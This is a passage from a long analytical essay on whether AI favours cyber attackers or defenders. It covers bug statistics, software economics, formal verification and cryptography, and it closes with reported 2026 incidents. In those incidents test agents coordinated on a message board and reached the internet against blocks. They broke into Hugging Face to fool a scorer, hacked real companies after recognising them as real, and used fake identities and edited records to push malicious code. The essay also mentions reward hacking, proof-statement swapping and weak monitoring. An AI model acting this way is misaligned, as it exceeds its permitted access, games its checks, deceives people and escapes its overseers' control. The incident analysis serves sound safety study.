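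Shi and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added Firefox. Known flaws per line of code fell over time in both, although newly written code did not become reliably safer. But XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* found no significant overall rise or fall in security bugs across projects, though some projects had strong trends up or down.

These studies can count only the flaws that somebody has found. Shi and colleagues collected 1,630 for Firefox over nine years. In 2026 a single search with Mythos led to 271 fixes, about a sixth of that total. The comparison is rough, because Mozilla may count bugs differently and some of the 271 may be in newer code. A clearer example is the 27-year-old bug that Mythos found in OpenBSD. It dates from around the start of Ozment and Schechter's study, and every search since then had missed it.

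Flaws seem to run out, but only for searchers of a given ability. A better searcher finds flaws that earlier ones missed, so a long decline in reports does not prove that defenders are nearly finished.

### What attackers kept in reserve

Evidence about flaws that attackers keep secret is much rarer. In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from a company that RAND calls "Busby" to keep it anonymous (The Intercept, 2017).

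The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the flaw was discovered. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile. Writing a working exploit took a median of 22 days, so the company's customers could expect to use most of them for a long time.

Ablon and Bogart suggest two explanations, which could both be true. Flaws may be so plentiful that two people searching the same program rarely find the same one, or the flaws in the stockpile may have been very hard to find. If flaws are plentiful, fixing one barely hinders an attacker, who can find another. If they are hard to find, each fix matters more, but defenders will rarely find the particular flaws that attackers hold.

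Other estimates differ. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, a seller of exploits said that the average life was closer to one year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that people rediscovered 12.7% of the flaws in its data, with rates from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android in 2016 and 2017. Differences between the samples probably explain some of the gap. Busby's researchers chose flaws they could turn into exploits and kept them secret, while Herr and colleagues studied flaws that became public.

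Even at the highest of these figures, most flaws had only one finder, which favours attackers in the mathematical models. Ablon and Bogart suggest the overlap may be small because private researchers use different methods, and fuzzing often finds different flaws from those a person finds by reading code. That difference should shrink if both sides come to rely on similar AI models.

### Fewer bugs per line, more lines

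Buterin bases his expectation that defenders will win partly on a graph in *My response to AI 2027* that shows the number of bugs per thousand lines of code falling over time. The graph relies on an AI-compiled survey and assumes "top-quality security techniques". Even if the numbers are right, they are what the most careful developers can achieve, and the developers of a hospital's booking system may do far worse.

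The graph also counts bugs, most of which don't affect security. Ozment and Schechter cite an estimate that well-written code has three to six defects per thousand lines. The vulnerabilities people reported in OpenBSD averaged 0.007 per thousand lines, several hundred times fewer. The number of vulnerabilities could fall more slowly than the number of other bugs, because users notice crashes but not security holes.

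The number of bugs in a code base is their density multiplied by the amount of code. If the code doubles every six years, as in Google's simulation, the density has to fall by 11% a year just to keep the number of bugs constant. If the density only halved in a decade, the code would have more than tripled and would contain about 60% more bugs. Something like this happened to Android in 2023, when the share of memory-safety flaws continued to fall but their number rose slightly. Google considered the unusually high number of reports that year to be in line with the growth of the code.

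Buterin expects most of the extra code to be in components that do not matter for security, and he points to sandboxing and other techniques that reduce the amount of code people have to trust. An attacker who wants to control a power station gains little from many extra bugs in its canteen's website if the website cannot reach the controls. A small, carefully checked core could therefore become safer even as the total number of bugs in the world rose.

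But it can be hard to tell which code belongs to the core. A phone's modem runs what is practically its own operating system, outside many of Android's protections. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* reports that Google's researchers ran code on Pixel modems over the internet. In April 2026 Google announced that it had moved one component of the modem's software to Rust, but the software still contains tens of megabytes of C and C++ code.

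### Who pays for insecure software

Better techniques often existed for years before most companies used them, and economics explains much of the delay. Buyers can compare the prices and features of programs but not their undiscovered flaws. The economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market, where sellers know more than buyers about which cars are bad.

Suppose a secure program is worth $100 to a customer and costs $80 to produce, while an insecure one is worth $60 and costs $50. If half the programs on sale are secure and customers cannot tell which, they will pay no more than the average value, $80. At that price, producers earn nothing on a secure program and $30 on an insecure one. Some producers of secure programs then cut corners or leave, customers lower their offers, and secure programs disappear even though customers would have paid enough to cover their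 cost.

Companies also escape much of the cost of a breach. *Cybersecurity and AI* points out that when a company fails to protect personal data, its customers risk identity theft. Suppose a breach would cost a company $10 million and its customers $90 million, and that spending $2 million a year on security would reduce the annual chance of a breach from 10% to 5%. This would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, but only $500,000 of that would be the company's own, so a company that looked only at its own costs would not spend the money.

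*Security Mindset* gives the example of TJX, an American retailer that suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but whose share price soon recovered. In the author's experience, the best predictor of how many security defects an organisation has is how strongly its leaders reward security. One employer threatened to dismiss any developer who marked a security defect as closed without fixing it.

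The success of Rust at Google did not depend on such threats. Vander Stoep reports that developers have to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and that the changes spend 25% less time in review. These gains gave Google a commercial reason to keep using Rust even if it didn't care about users' safety. AI could help in a similar way by making secure code and careful testing cheap. But it makes careless code even cheaper, and buyers still cannot easily tell which code is secure.

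### Attackers of a new kind

In nearly all these cases the attackers were people, capable attackers were scarce, and many had something to lose. *Cybersecurity and AI* suggests that critical infrastructure keeps running more because governments able to attack it have chosen not to than because it is secure. The US government says that the Chinese operation Volt Typhoon has already gained access to American infrastructure and could use that access for disruptive attacks. If restraint is much of the reason there has been no digital catastrophe for decades, that record is weak evidence that the defences are good.

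AI reduces the shortage of hacking skill for anyone who can run a capable model, but it doesn't remove the reasons people and governments have for holding back. A criminal who uses AI can still go to prison, and a government that uses it can still face retaliation. Only a rogue AI agent has no reason to fear either. Its developer does have reason to fear them, and so has a motive to prevent attacks.

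Worms are the nearest precedent for an attacker that works faster than people can respond, but they also show that speed alone is not decisive. Slammer had only one method of attack, so a machine with the right patch was immune. A researcher halted much of WannaCry's spread by registering a web address that the worm checked before doing any damage. An AI agent, by contrast, would try something else if its exploit failed, as OpenAI's agents did when most of their 17,000 actions against Hugging Face achieved nothing.

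No past attacker has been better than every defender at understanding software. The NSA was far ahead of the hospitals that WannaCry hit, but Microsoft's engineers could understand and fix the flaw once they knew about it. Yudkowsky's argument concerns an attacker whose methods defenders might not understand even after an attack. The closest historical parallel is the discovery of a new type of flaw. Developers took years to work out the right fix for cross-site scripting, but attackers were still learning too. A much more capable AI might understand such a flaw fully from the start, and keep using it while defenders were still adding to their lists of bad inputs.

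Some successful defences would be more useful against such an attacker than others. A filter works only if its author has anticipated the attack. Memory-safe languages, output encoding and default firewalls block whole categories of attack, including versions nobody has thought of yet, so a cleverer attacker gains little within those categories. They do not protect against stolen passwords or flaws outside those categories, and their own code can contain mistakes.

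## Whether software can be proved secure and old systems replaced

The most thorough way to block a whole category of attacks is *formal verification*, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. If engineers could prove the world's important software free of exploitable flaws, even a superhuman attacker could not exploit it. Darmani, the programming-tools researcher who opened the LessWrong discussion on cybersecurity and AI risk, believes that unhackable systems are quite possible and argues that every vulnerability exists because somebody made a coding mistake or relied on a false assumption.

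### What a proof establishes

Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?*, explains the idea with the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 and so on. Suppose a programmer claims that every third number their Fibonacci program produces is even and the rest are odd. A tester could check the first ten numbers, but that wouldn't prove the claim holds for the eleventh.

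A proof covers every number at once. The first three are odd, odd and even. If any group of three follows that pattern, the next group must follow it too:

- odd + even = odd
- even + odd = odd
- odd + odd = even

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in a form that a computer can check. Its checker rejects a proof if any step does not follow from the ones before it.

A security version of the claim about even numbers is that no message, whatever its length or content, can make a program write outside the memory set aside for it. Proving this rules out every buffer overflow in the program, including those that nobody has thought of.

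But the proof covers only the claim. A program that printed 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 forever would also satisfy the claim about odd and even numbers, although every number after the second would be wrong. The builder in Yudkowsky's password story made this kind of mistake by proving which replies the program could give but forgetting how long it took to give them.

### A verified kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, a *microkernel*, or operating-system core with as few functions as possible. It isolates programs from each other and lets them communicate only in permitted ways. A kernel is a good place to start verifying software because a flaw there can defeat every other control on the machine, as the practitioner in the LessWrong discussion warned.

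Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4, says the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code, of which the group verified 7,500. The proof took 200,000 lines, and the whole project, including design and much new research, took about 25 person-years. That is roughly 27 lines of proof for each verified line of code, and 300 verified lines per person-year. At this rate, verifying the 54 million lines of real code used in DARPA's AI contest would take 180,000 person-years. Later projects can reuse the tools, so the true figure would be lower, but the amount of work helps explain why few companies tried.

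The central proof shows that the C code does exactly what the specification describes. Another shows that the machine code the processor runs matches the C code, so a faulty compiler (the program that translates C into machine code) cannot invalidate the first proof. Further proofs show that an application cannot read or change another's data without permission, or interfere with the other's access to resources. Some of these proofs exist only for certain types of processor.

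The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since the team completed the central proof in 2009. In the same period, people found errors in versions of the kernel that the proofs do not cover, such as the one for multiple processors. They also found small errors in every kind of unverified code inside the verified versions, including the code that starts the machine. These discoveries make it unlikely that the verified code has a clean record only because nobody searched it for errors.

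### An aircraft under attack

In 2013 professional testers broke into an unmanned version of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, they could have crashed it or flown it wherever they liked. DARPA had hired them for its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which was meant to test whether formal verification could protect real vehicles.

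Researchers began with a hobbyist's quadcopter and used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025). They then applied the same approach to the helicopter. They installed seL4 with two partitions on its mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs the computer that flies the aircraft. Fisher explains in *Formal Methods at Scale* that one partition held the code that security depended on and the other ran the camera software on an ordinary copy of Linux.

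The testers spent six weeks trying to break into the new system and failed. DARPA then gave them control of the camera partition, as if they had already broken in, and they could not get out of it. In February 2017 the team repeated the attack during a flight, using malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The attack succeeded against some subsystems but did not affect the flying. DARPA was confident enough to put two test pilots on board.

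This is an exception to practitioners' expectation that a foothold on almost any working machine leads to total control of it. The protection held even though most of the programs on the aircraft were unverified and Linux presumably had as many flaws as usual. The researchers had verified only the isolation between programs and a few small components that controlled what could pass between them. Boeing's engineers did most of the rebuilding.

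However, the approach works only if security depends on which components can communicate with each other. It can enforce the rule that every command to the flight computer must come from the ground station, but not the rule that those commands must be sensible. The researchers also assumed that the encryption was unbreakable and did not try to prevent radio jamming.

DARPA says that nobody has hacked the system to this day, and that proving software correct "implies someone cannot hack it". The second statement goes too far. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025), for example, describes an attack that threatens drones protected by the HACMS approach alone. An attacker with thousands of AI agents could also put in far more than six weeks of human effort. The extra effort would be useless against the properties that the researchers proved, but it could help the attacker find weaknesses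 that the proofs don't cover.

### What lies outside the proof

When Darmani brought up unhackable systems, the practitioner replied that calling them that greatly overstated what formal verification could do. To justify the word, people would have to specify the correct behaviour of a huge, constantly changing system and of every complicated part inside it. Darmani agreed with nearly all of this and said there were other similar problems, but wanted to discuss what would happen if engineers solved them.

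Buterin's essay collects cases in which verified software failed. The makers of CompCert, a verified compiler, had not specified the maximum size of a certain number, so the compiler could produce one too large for the space available. In November 2025 a researcher found that a partly verified cryptographic library gave different keys on different machines, because of a mistake in code its makers had not finished verifying. Buterin says the developers in these cases either verified only some of the code and underestimated the danger in the rest, or forgot to state a property that mattered.

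Hardware can fail to do what the proof assumes. In an attack called *Rowhammer*, a program reads one row of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in the neighbouring rows flip. This changes data without any program writing to it, even if every program is provably correct. Darmani says that none of the verified systems in the discussion guarantees protection against this. seL4's confidentiality proof also doesn't cover information leaked through timing. An attacker a few metres away may be able to work out a secret key from a device's electrical signals.

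The configuration problem can be partly solved. A system like the helicopter's contains tens of thousands of internal objects and permissions, and one wrong setting could break the isolation. The HACMS researchers therefore used a tool that generates the settings from a simple description and proves that the settings match it. An ordinary company has no such description. Its settings have accumulated over years, and nobody may know which are deliberate.

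Proof is less effective against stolen passwords and deceived employees. A verified login page lets in anyone with the right password, as its specification requires. A proof that Equifax's databases checked passwords correctly would not have kept out intruders who had already found valid ones. Most of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated also began without an exploit, so attackers would still have plenty to try even if every program were proved correct.

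### When AI writes the proofs

Darmani's critics also objected to the cost. The practitioner guessed that a company that took security seriously enough to make a real difference would need at least twice as much time and money as a careless competitor, which would have taken the market by the time the company's product came out. Another participant estimated that verifiable software takes five to ten times as long to write, and that writing all software this way would cost the world trillions of dollars a year to prevent tens of billions in losses. Sourbut's estimate of losses from cybercrime is much higher, at trillions a year, but even on that estimate verifying all software would not be good value.

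One participant expected future coding assistants to write proofs along with the code, which would reduce the cost. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) also forecast that AI would move formal verification from the fringe of software engineering into the mainstream.

AI can now write very large proofs, and the clearest examples are in mathematics. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, and the agents' work exposed mostly minor errors in it.

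Programmers report a similar change on a smaller scale. *Part 1 of an explainer series on formally verifying DeFi in Lean* says that proofs of sizeable programs used to take several person-years, and that AI can now write them. Six months earlier, AI had needed human help to get past obstacles in the same experiment. In *evm-smith*, AI wrote an 86-byte financial program for the Ethereum network and a proof of its solvency. Some verified code is in everyday use. The developers of Lean (2026) describe a component of Amazon's cloud service that adds random noise to data to protect privacy. It has more than 12,000 lines of proof and runs over twice as fast as a comparable unverified program, so verified software need not be slow. Other engineers have rewritten Microsoft's main cryptographic library in Rust and are verifying it.

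### Why a browser is harder than Fermat

Fermat's Last Theorem has a very long proof but a short statement. If *n* is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

*aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*.

Anyone who understands that sentence can see that it is the right thing to prove, and the sentence will never change. AI can then work on the proof for as long as it takes, while a computer checks every step.

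Nobody can define a secure web browser in one sentence. A browser has to run programs written by strangers, display their pages and protect the user's passwords. If a criminal builds a perfect copy of a bank's website, a browser that displays it follows the technical rules of the web but does not do what the user would want. Buterin argues that software is secure in the ordinary sense when it matches human expectations, and that no proof can establish this because nobody can state those expectations in full. Browsers also change every few weeks, and each change may require new proofs.

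People can specify parts of a browser, though. For example, they can state the rule that a website's code must stay inside its sandbox, or define the format of an image file. DARPA says that roughly 80% of catalogued vulnerabilities are related to *parsing*, in which a program converts outside input, such as a file, into data it can use. A parser with a clear specification is much easier to verify than the whole browser, and Mozilla's engineers could verify one without waiting for a definition of security.

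Buterin thinks verification works best when the goal is much simpler than the program that achieves it. For harder cases, he suggests stating the same intention in several ways and checking that the versions agree, for example by proving that a fast program always gives the same answers as a slow but readable one. This reduces the risk of error, but ten implementations that provably match could still all contain the same fatal mistake. In *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, Hirai (2026) adds that people should start with programming languages that take a few pages to describe, since some take tens of thousands.

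Somebody also has to check what the AI proved. Buterin mentions an AI model that replaced the statement it had to prove with an easier one, which is the same sort of cheating that Gray Swan measures. The proof checker would not catch this, because the proof of the easier statement is still correct. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's commentary, similarly says that the value of a Lean proof depends heavily on how the theorem is worded, and that judging the wording often takes a human expert.

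Verification nevertheless partly answers Demski's worry that misaligned AIs would write poor defences. A person looking for a flaw that an AI has hidden in an ordinary program may have to search thousands of lines. If the AI must also prove that the program has a certain property, software can check the proof, and the person only has to read the statement of what was proved. People would then need to trust the checker and their own reading, but not the AI's intentions. This helps most when the statement is short. Buterin admits that some statements are no simpler than the code, and in those cases an untrustworthy AI would have nearly as much room to hide a flaw as before.

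His essay ends by describing a world in which software has a small secure core and a large insecure edge. The core would include operating-system kernels, Ethereum and, he hopes, some hardware. Developers would use AI to verify the core and keep it small. Hastily written programs at the edge would run in sandboxes with as few permissions as possible. Bankless, a cryptocurrency news outlet, quotes him presenting this as a reply to people who think AI bug-finding makes secure code impossible.

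The HACMS helicopter had this design on a small scale, so it can be built. But Buterin's leading example, *evm.asm*, a verified version of the program that executes Ethereum's transactions, is at an early stage. *evm.asm* warns users in capital letters not to use it for anything of value.

### Old code and abandoned machines

AI has also made it much cheaper to replace old code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, converted Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. It converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days. Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer put the AI bill at about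 $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

These figures weaken Google's case for leaving old code in place, since even a modest gain in safety may now justify the cost of rewriting it. Old code may also be less safe than it seemed, as the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug suggests.

Rewriting a program in a safer language does not prove it secure, however. Moving a program to Rust prevents most buffer overflows and similar errors, as Android's experience showed, but if the old program lacks a permission check, a faithful translation will lack it too. The translator, human or AI, may also introduce new mistakes. Engineers could ask an AI to prove that the new program always behaves like the old one, apart from the memory errors. That would catch accidental changes, but it would also mean the new program had kept every flaw in the old one's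 logic.

Sumner and GitHub also had the advantage of working with maintained software. They had the source code, knew what the program was for and could send the new version to users. If the maker of a ten-year-old security camera has gone bankrupt, the source code may be lost. The chip may also be too small for modern software, or may accept only updates that carry the maker's digital signature. AI might be able to reconstruct the program from the machine code, but somebody would still have to find every camera and persuade its owner to allow the update. The practical choices for such devices are to replace the hardware, disconnect it or put a barrier in front of it.

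Replacement is slow even if the new devices are perfect. If owners replace a type of equipment at a steady rate over 15 years, 80% of the old machines are still in use after three years. Industrial equipment can last longer than 15 years, and owners have no commercial reason to replace a working machine early.

The HACMS researchers offer a quicker way to protect some systems, which they compare to reinforcing an old building against earthquakes. They left the vulnerable software unchanged and put a verified barrier around it. An engineer could do the same for an old factory controller by connecting it to the network only through a small verified device that passes on a few permitted commands. The controller would keep all its flaws, but most attackers could no longer send it the inputs that trigger them. The owner would still have to know that the controller exists and be willing to pay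 for the protection.

### When an assumption fails

Security proofs in cryptography usually depend on assumptions that could turn out to be wrong. Designers can rarely prove outright that nobody can break their encryption, so they prove that anyone who broke it could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard. Buterin gives the example of Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Researchers have written a Lean proof that eavesdroppers cannot tell one of its secret keys from random data unless they can solve one such problem. Decades of failed attempts to solve a problem can make people confident that it is hard, but they do not prove it.

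On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each had discovered weaknesses in some widely used internet cryptography while testing its unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the algorithms' mathematics, so they have been there from the start. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the public faces no immediate threat. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agrees, according to Smout's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and "valid" and said it concerned algorithms in current use.

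A proof that a system is secure if a certain problem is hard remains correct after a discovery like this makes the problem easy, but it no longer establishes that the system is secure. Similarly, if an attacker learned to forge the ground station's commands, the helicopter's verified software would pass them to the flight computer, exactly as specified.

Defenders were lucky that replacements already existed. Quantum computers could break much of today's encryption, so cryptographers have spent years designing *post-quantum* algorithms based on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards. Whitehouse says these newer methods already protect 70% of internet traffic in the UK. The two companies have brought forward their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027. The NCSC's targets remain 2031 for the most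 important services and 2035 for everything else.

AI may weaken the replacements too. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures that no production system yet relied on. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind two of the official standards. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* quotes an IBM researcher who says the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with more than 300 digits. The standards are therefore safe from this attack, but the work lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in that branch of mathematics, according to ANI's *NSA Accelerates Move to Post Quantum Encryption for Critical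 Systems*.

So organisations need to be able to change algorithms quickly, whichever one they choose now. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that readiness should be measured by this agility rather than by faith in any one algorithm. Organisations can also combine two algorithms based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing within some period, the chance of both failing would be 1%. The failures may not be independent if the same AI is attacking both algorithms, but using two is still safer than using one.

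Changing a cryptographic algorithm is easiest for a web service that one company controls. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the agency's warning that some devices cannot change how they check that their own software is genuine. Their owners may have to buy new hardware. Otherwise, an attacker who could forge the maker's signature might get a device to accept malicious software as a legitimate update, even if engineers had verified every line of the original software.

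A later change also cannot protect information that an adversary has already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they can decrypt it. A bank that adopts a better algorithm for new messages cannot re-encrypt the copies of old messages that an adversary holds.

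## The AI break-ins of 2026 and how each side reads them

In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AISI each found that AI agents they were testing had attacked real people or organisations. Writers on both sides of the debate cite these cases, because alignment and cyber defence both failed in them. All the attacks happened during tests of hacking skill, for which the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often agents attack anyone during ordinary work, though they do show how the protections can fail.

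### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

The trouble at OpenAI began in May, while the company was training models it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent needed a file it could not download, so it left a note on an internal service that supplied agents with software, asking others to "upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. By 26 May some of them had used the service to get internet access, which OpenAI had meant to block. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access.

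In late June OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a known vulnerability in a program to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. Some agents gave themselves administrator rights on the shared service instead. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about suspicious scanning of the internal network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and a way into the network. The staff on call advised that the test could continue.

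A week later the agents overloaded the service and it went down. This time the responders found an unauthorised account, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. But the leaders in charge of the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

People at OpenAI had noticed something wrong three times in six weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes this as a failure to act on warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

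### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July the agents set up a new message board, and by the next day some had reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the same service. They reasoned that Hugging Face might host material related to ExploitGym. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' working credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. The next day agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

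OpenAI says its agents ran code on 41 production servers. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging.

The agents did little damage given how much access they had. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Hugging Face engineers who reconstructed the attack. They found that the only customer content the agents accessed was a set of test solutions in five datasets. The agents also read some technical records of search queries. Adrien Carreira, one of the engineers, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. The agents did alter a private code repository, but the change never reached users.

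The agents took about 17,000 actions. According to the engineers, those that succeeded exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unsafe handling of uploaded data, overly broad access and credentials that stayed valid for too long.

Mowshowitz asks why Hugging Face had not fixed weaknesses that it already knew about, while OpenAI describes two of the flaws as zero-days. Both descriptions can be right, since engineers can understand a kind of mistake for decades without anyone noticing it in a particular program.

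Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company uses language models to sort through security alerts, and that it noticed the attack when several signals together pointed to an intrusion. The attack had run over a weekend, and afterwards the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing who the attacker was. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. It realised only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, after an alarm about a different incident, in which agents had since broken into OpenAI's research systems. Axios reports that they could read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Hugging Face had therefore noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI might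 have taken even longer if the agents had left its own systems alone.

OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. An alert alone would not have been enough, as the events of 27 June showed. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

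### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI and Hugging Face both said at first that the agents had wanted to steal the test's answers. An outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, concluded that the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not think this would be enough, because ExploitGym's published materials describe a scorer that also checks whether an agent used the intended vulnerability, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack.

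OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The agents could have submitted their flags at the start, and the attack did not raise their scores.

Impossible tasks seem to have pushed many of the agents towards cheating. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

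Training had also reinforced cheating in the main model. OpenAI found that one agent, asked to recreate a program without seeing the original, had exploited a flaw to access the original and copied it. The agent received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common over the training run.

Some agents refused to take part. One called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and stayed out. Another doubted that it was allowed to attack Hugging Face and paused, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Nearly all these agents were copies of the same model, so a model can evidently refuse in one run and attack in another. A few transcripts of a model behaving well are therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

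The investigation had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, though they say it removed nothing important beyond what they note in the text. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the earlier warnings and most of the attack on OpenAI itself. The investigators could not run the main model. They had too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse them, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Commenters in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong discussion of the findings, objected that this method would fail if AI systems were covering for one another. The investigators caught one AI analyst playing down an agent's deception, but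 saw no sign that it did so on purpose.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other and left the internet connected, so the models did not need to escape from anything.

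In the first case, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was meant to attack shared its name with a real one. The model attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but that never led it to stop. Twice it persuaded itself that the real company must be part of the exercise.

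Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, expecting a fictional company to install it. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. Early on, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was not on the real internet, partly because the computer's clock gave the year as 2026.

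The third model, which Anthropic was using only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were doing what the test asked while holding a false belief that Anthropic had given them. That fairly describes much of what happened, but it does not excuse Opus 4.7, which kept going after it had worked out that the belief was false. Mythos 5 is harder to judge because it correctly suspected the belief was false, then reasoned itself out of that suspicion. Mowshowitz thinks a model should refuse to publish such a package even when it believes it is in a simulation, since it might be wrong. Anthropic also says that the lengths Mythos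 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed.

The newest of the three models behaved best, which gives Anthropic "cautious optimism", but the three models faced different situations. Only one run ended with the model stopping because the target was real, and by then the break-in had already happened.

The victims' defences did little to stop Claude, which used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed anything.

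### Agents that tried to deceive people

AISI, by contrast, had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that the agents aimed at real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

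In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

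The attempts failed. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. AISI discovered the activity through its own monitoring on 28 July, three days after it began, from unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Staff shut everything down within an hour.

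AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. It explains that models with alignment training had not clearly seemed to need such instructions.

### An alignment failure, a defence failure or carelessness

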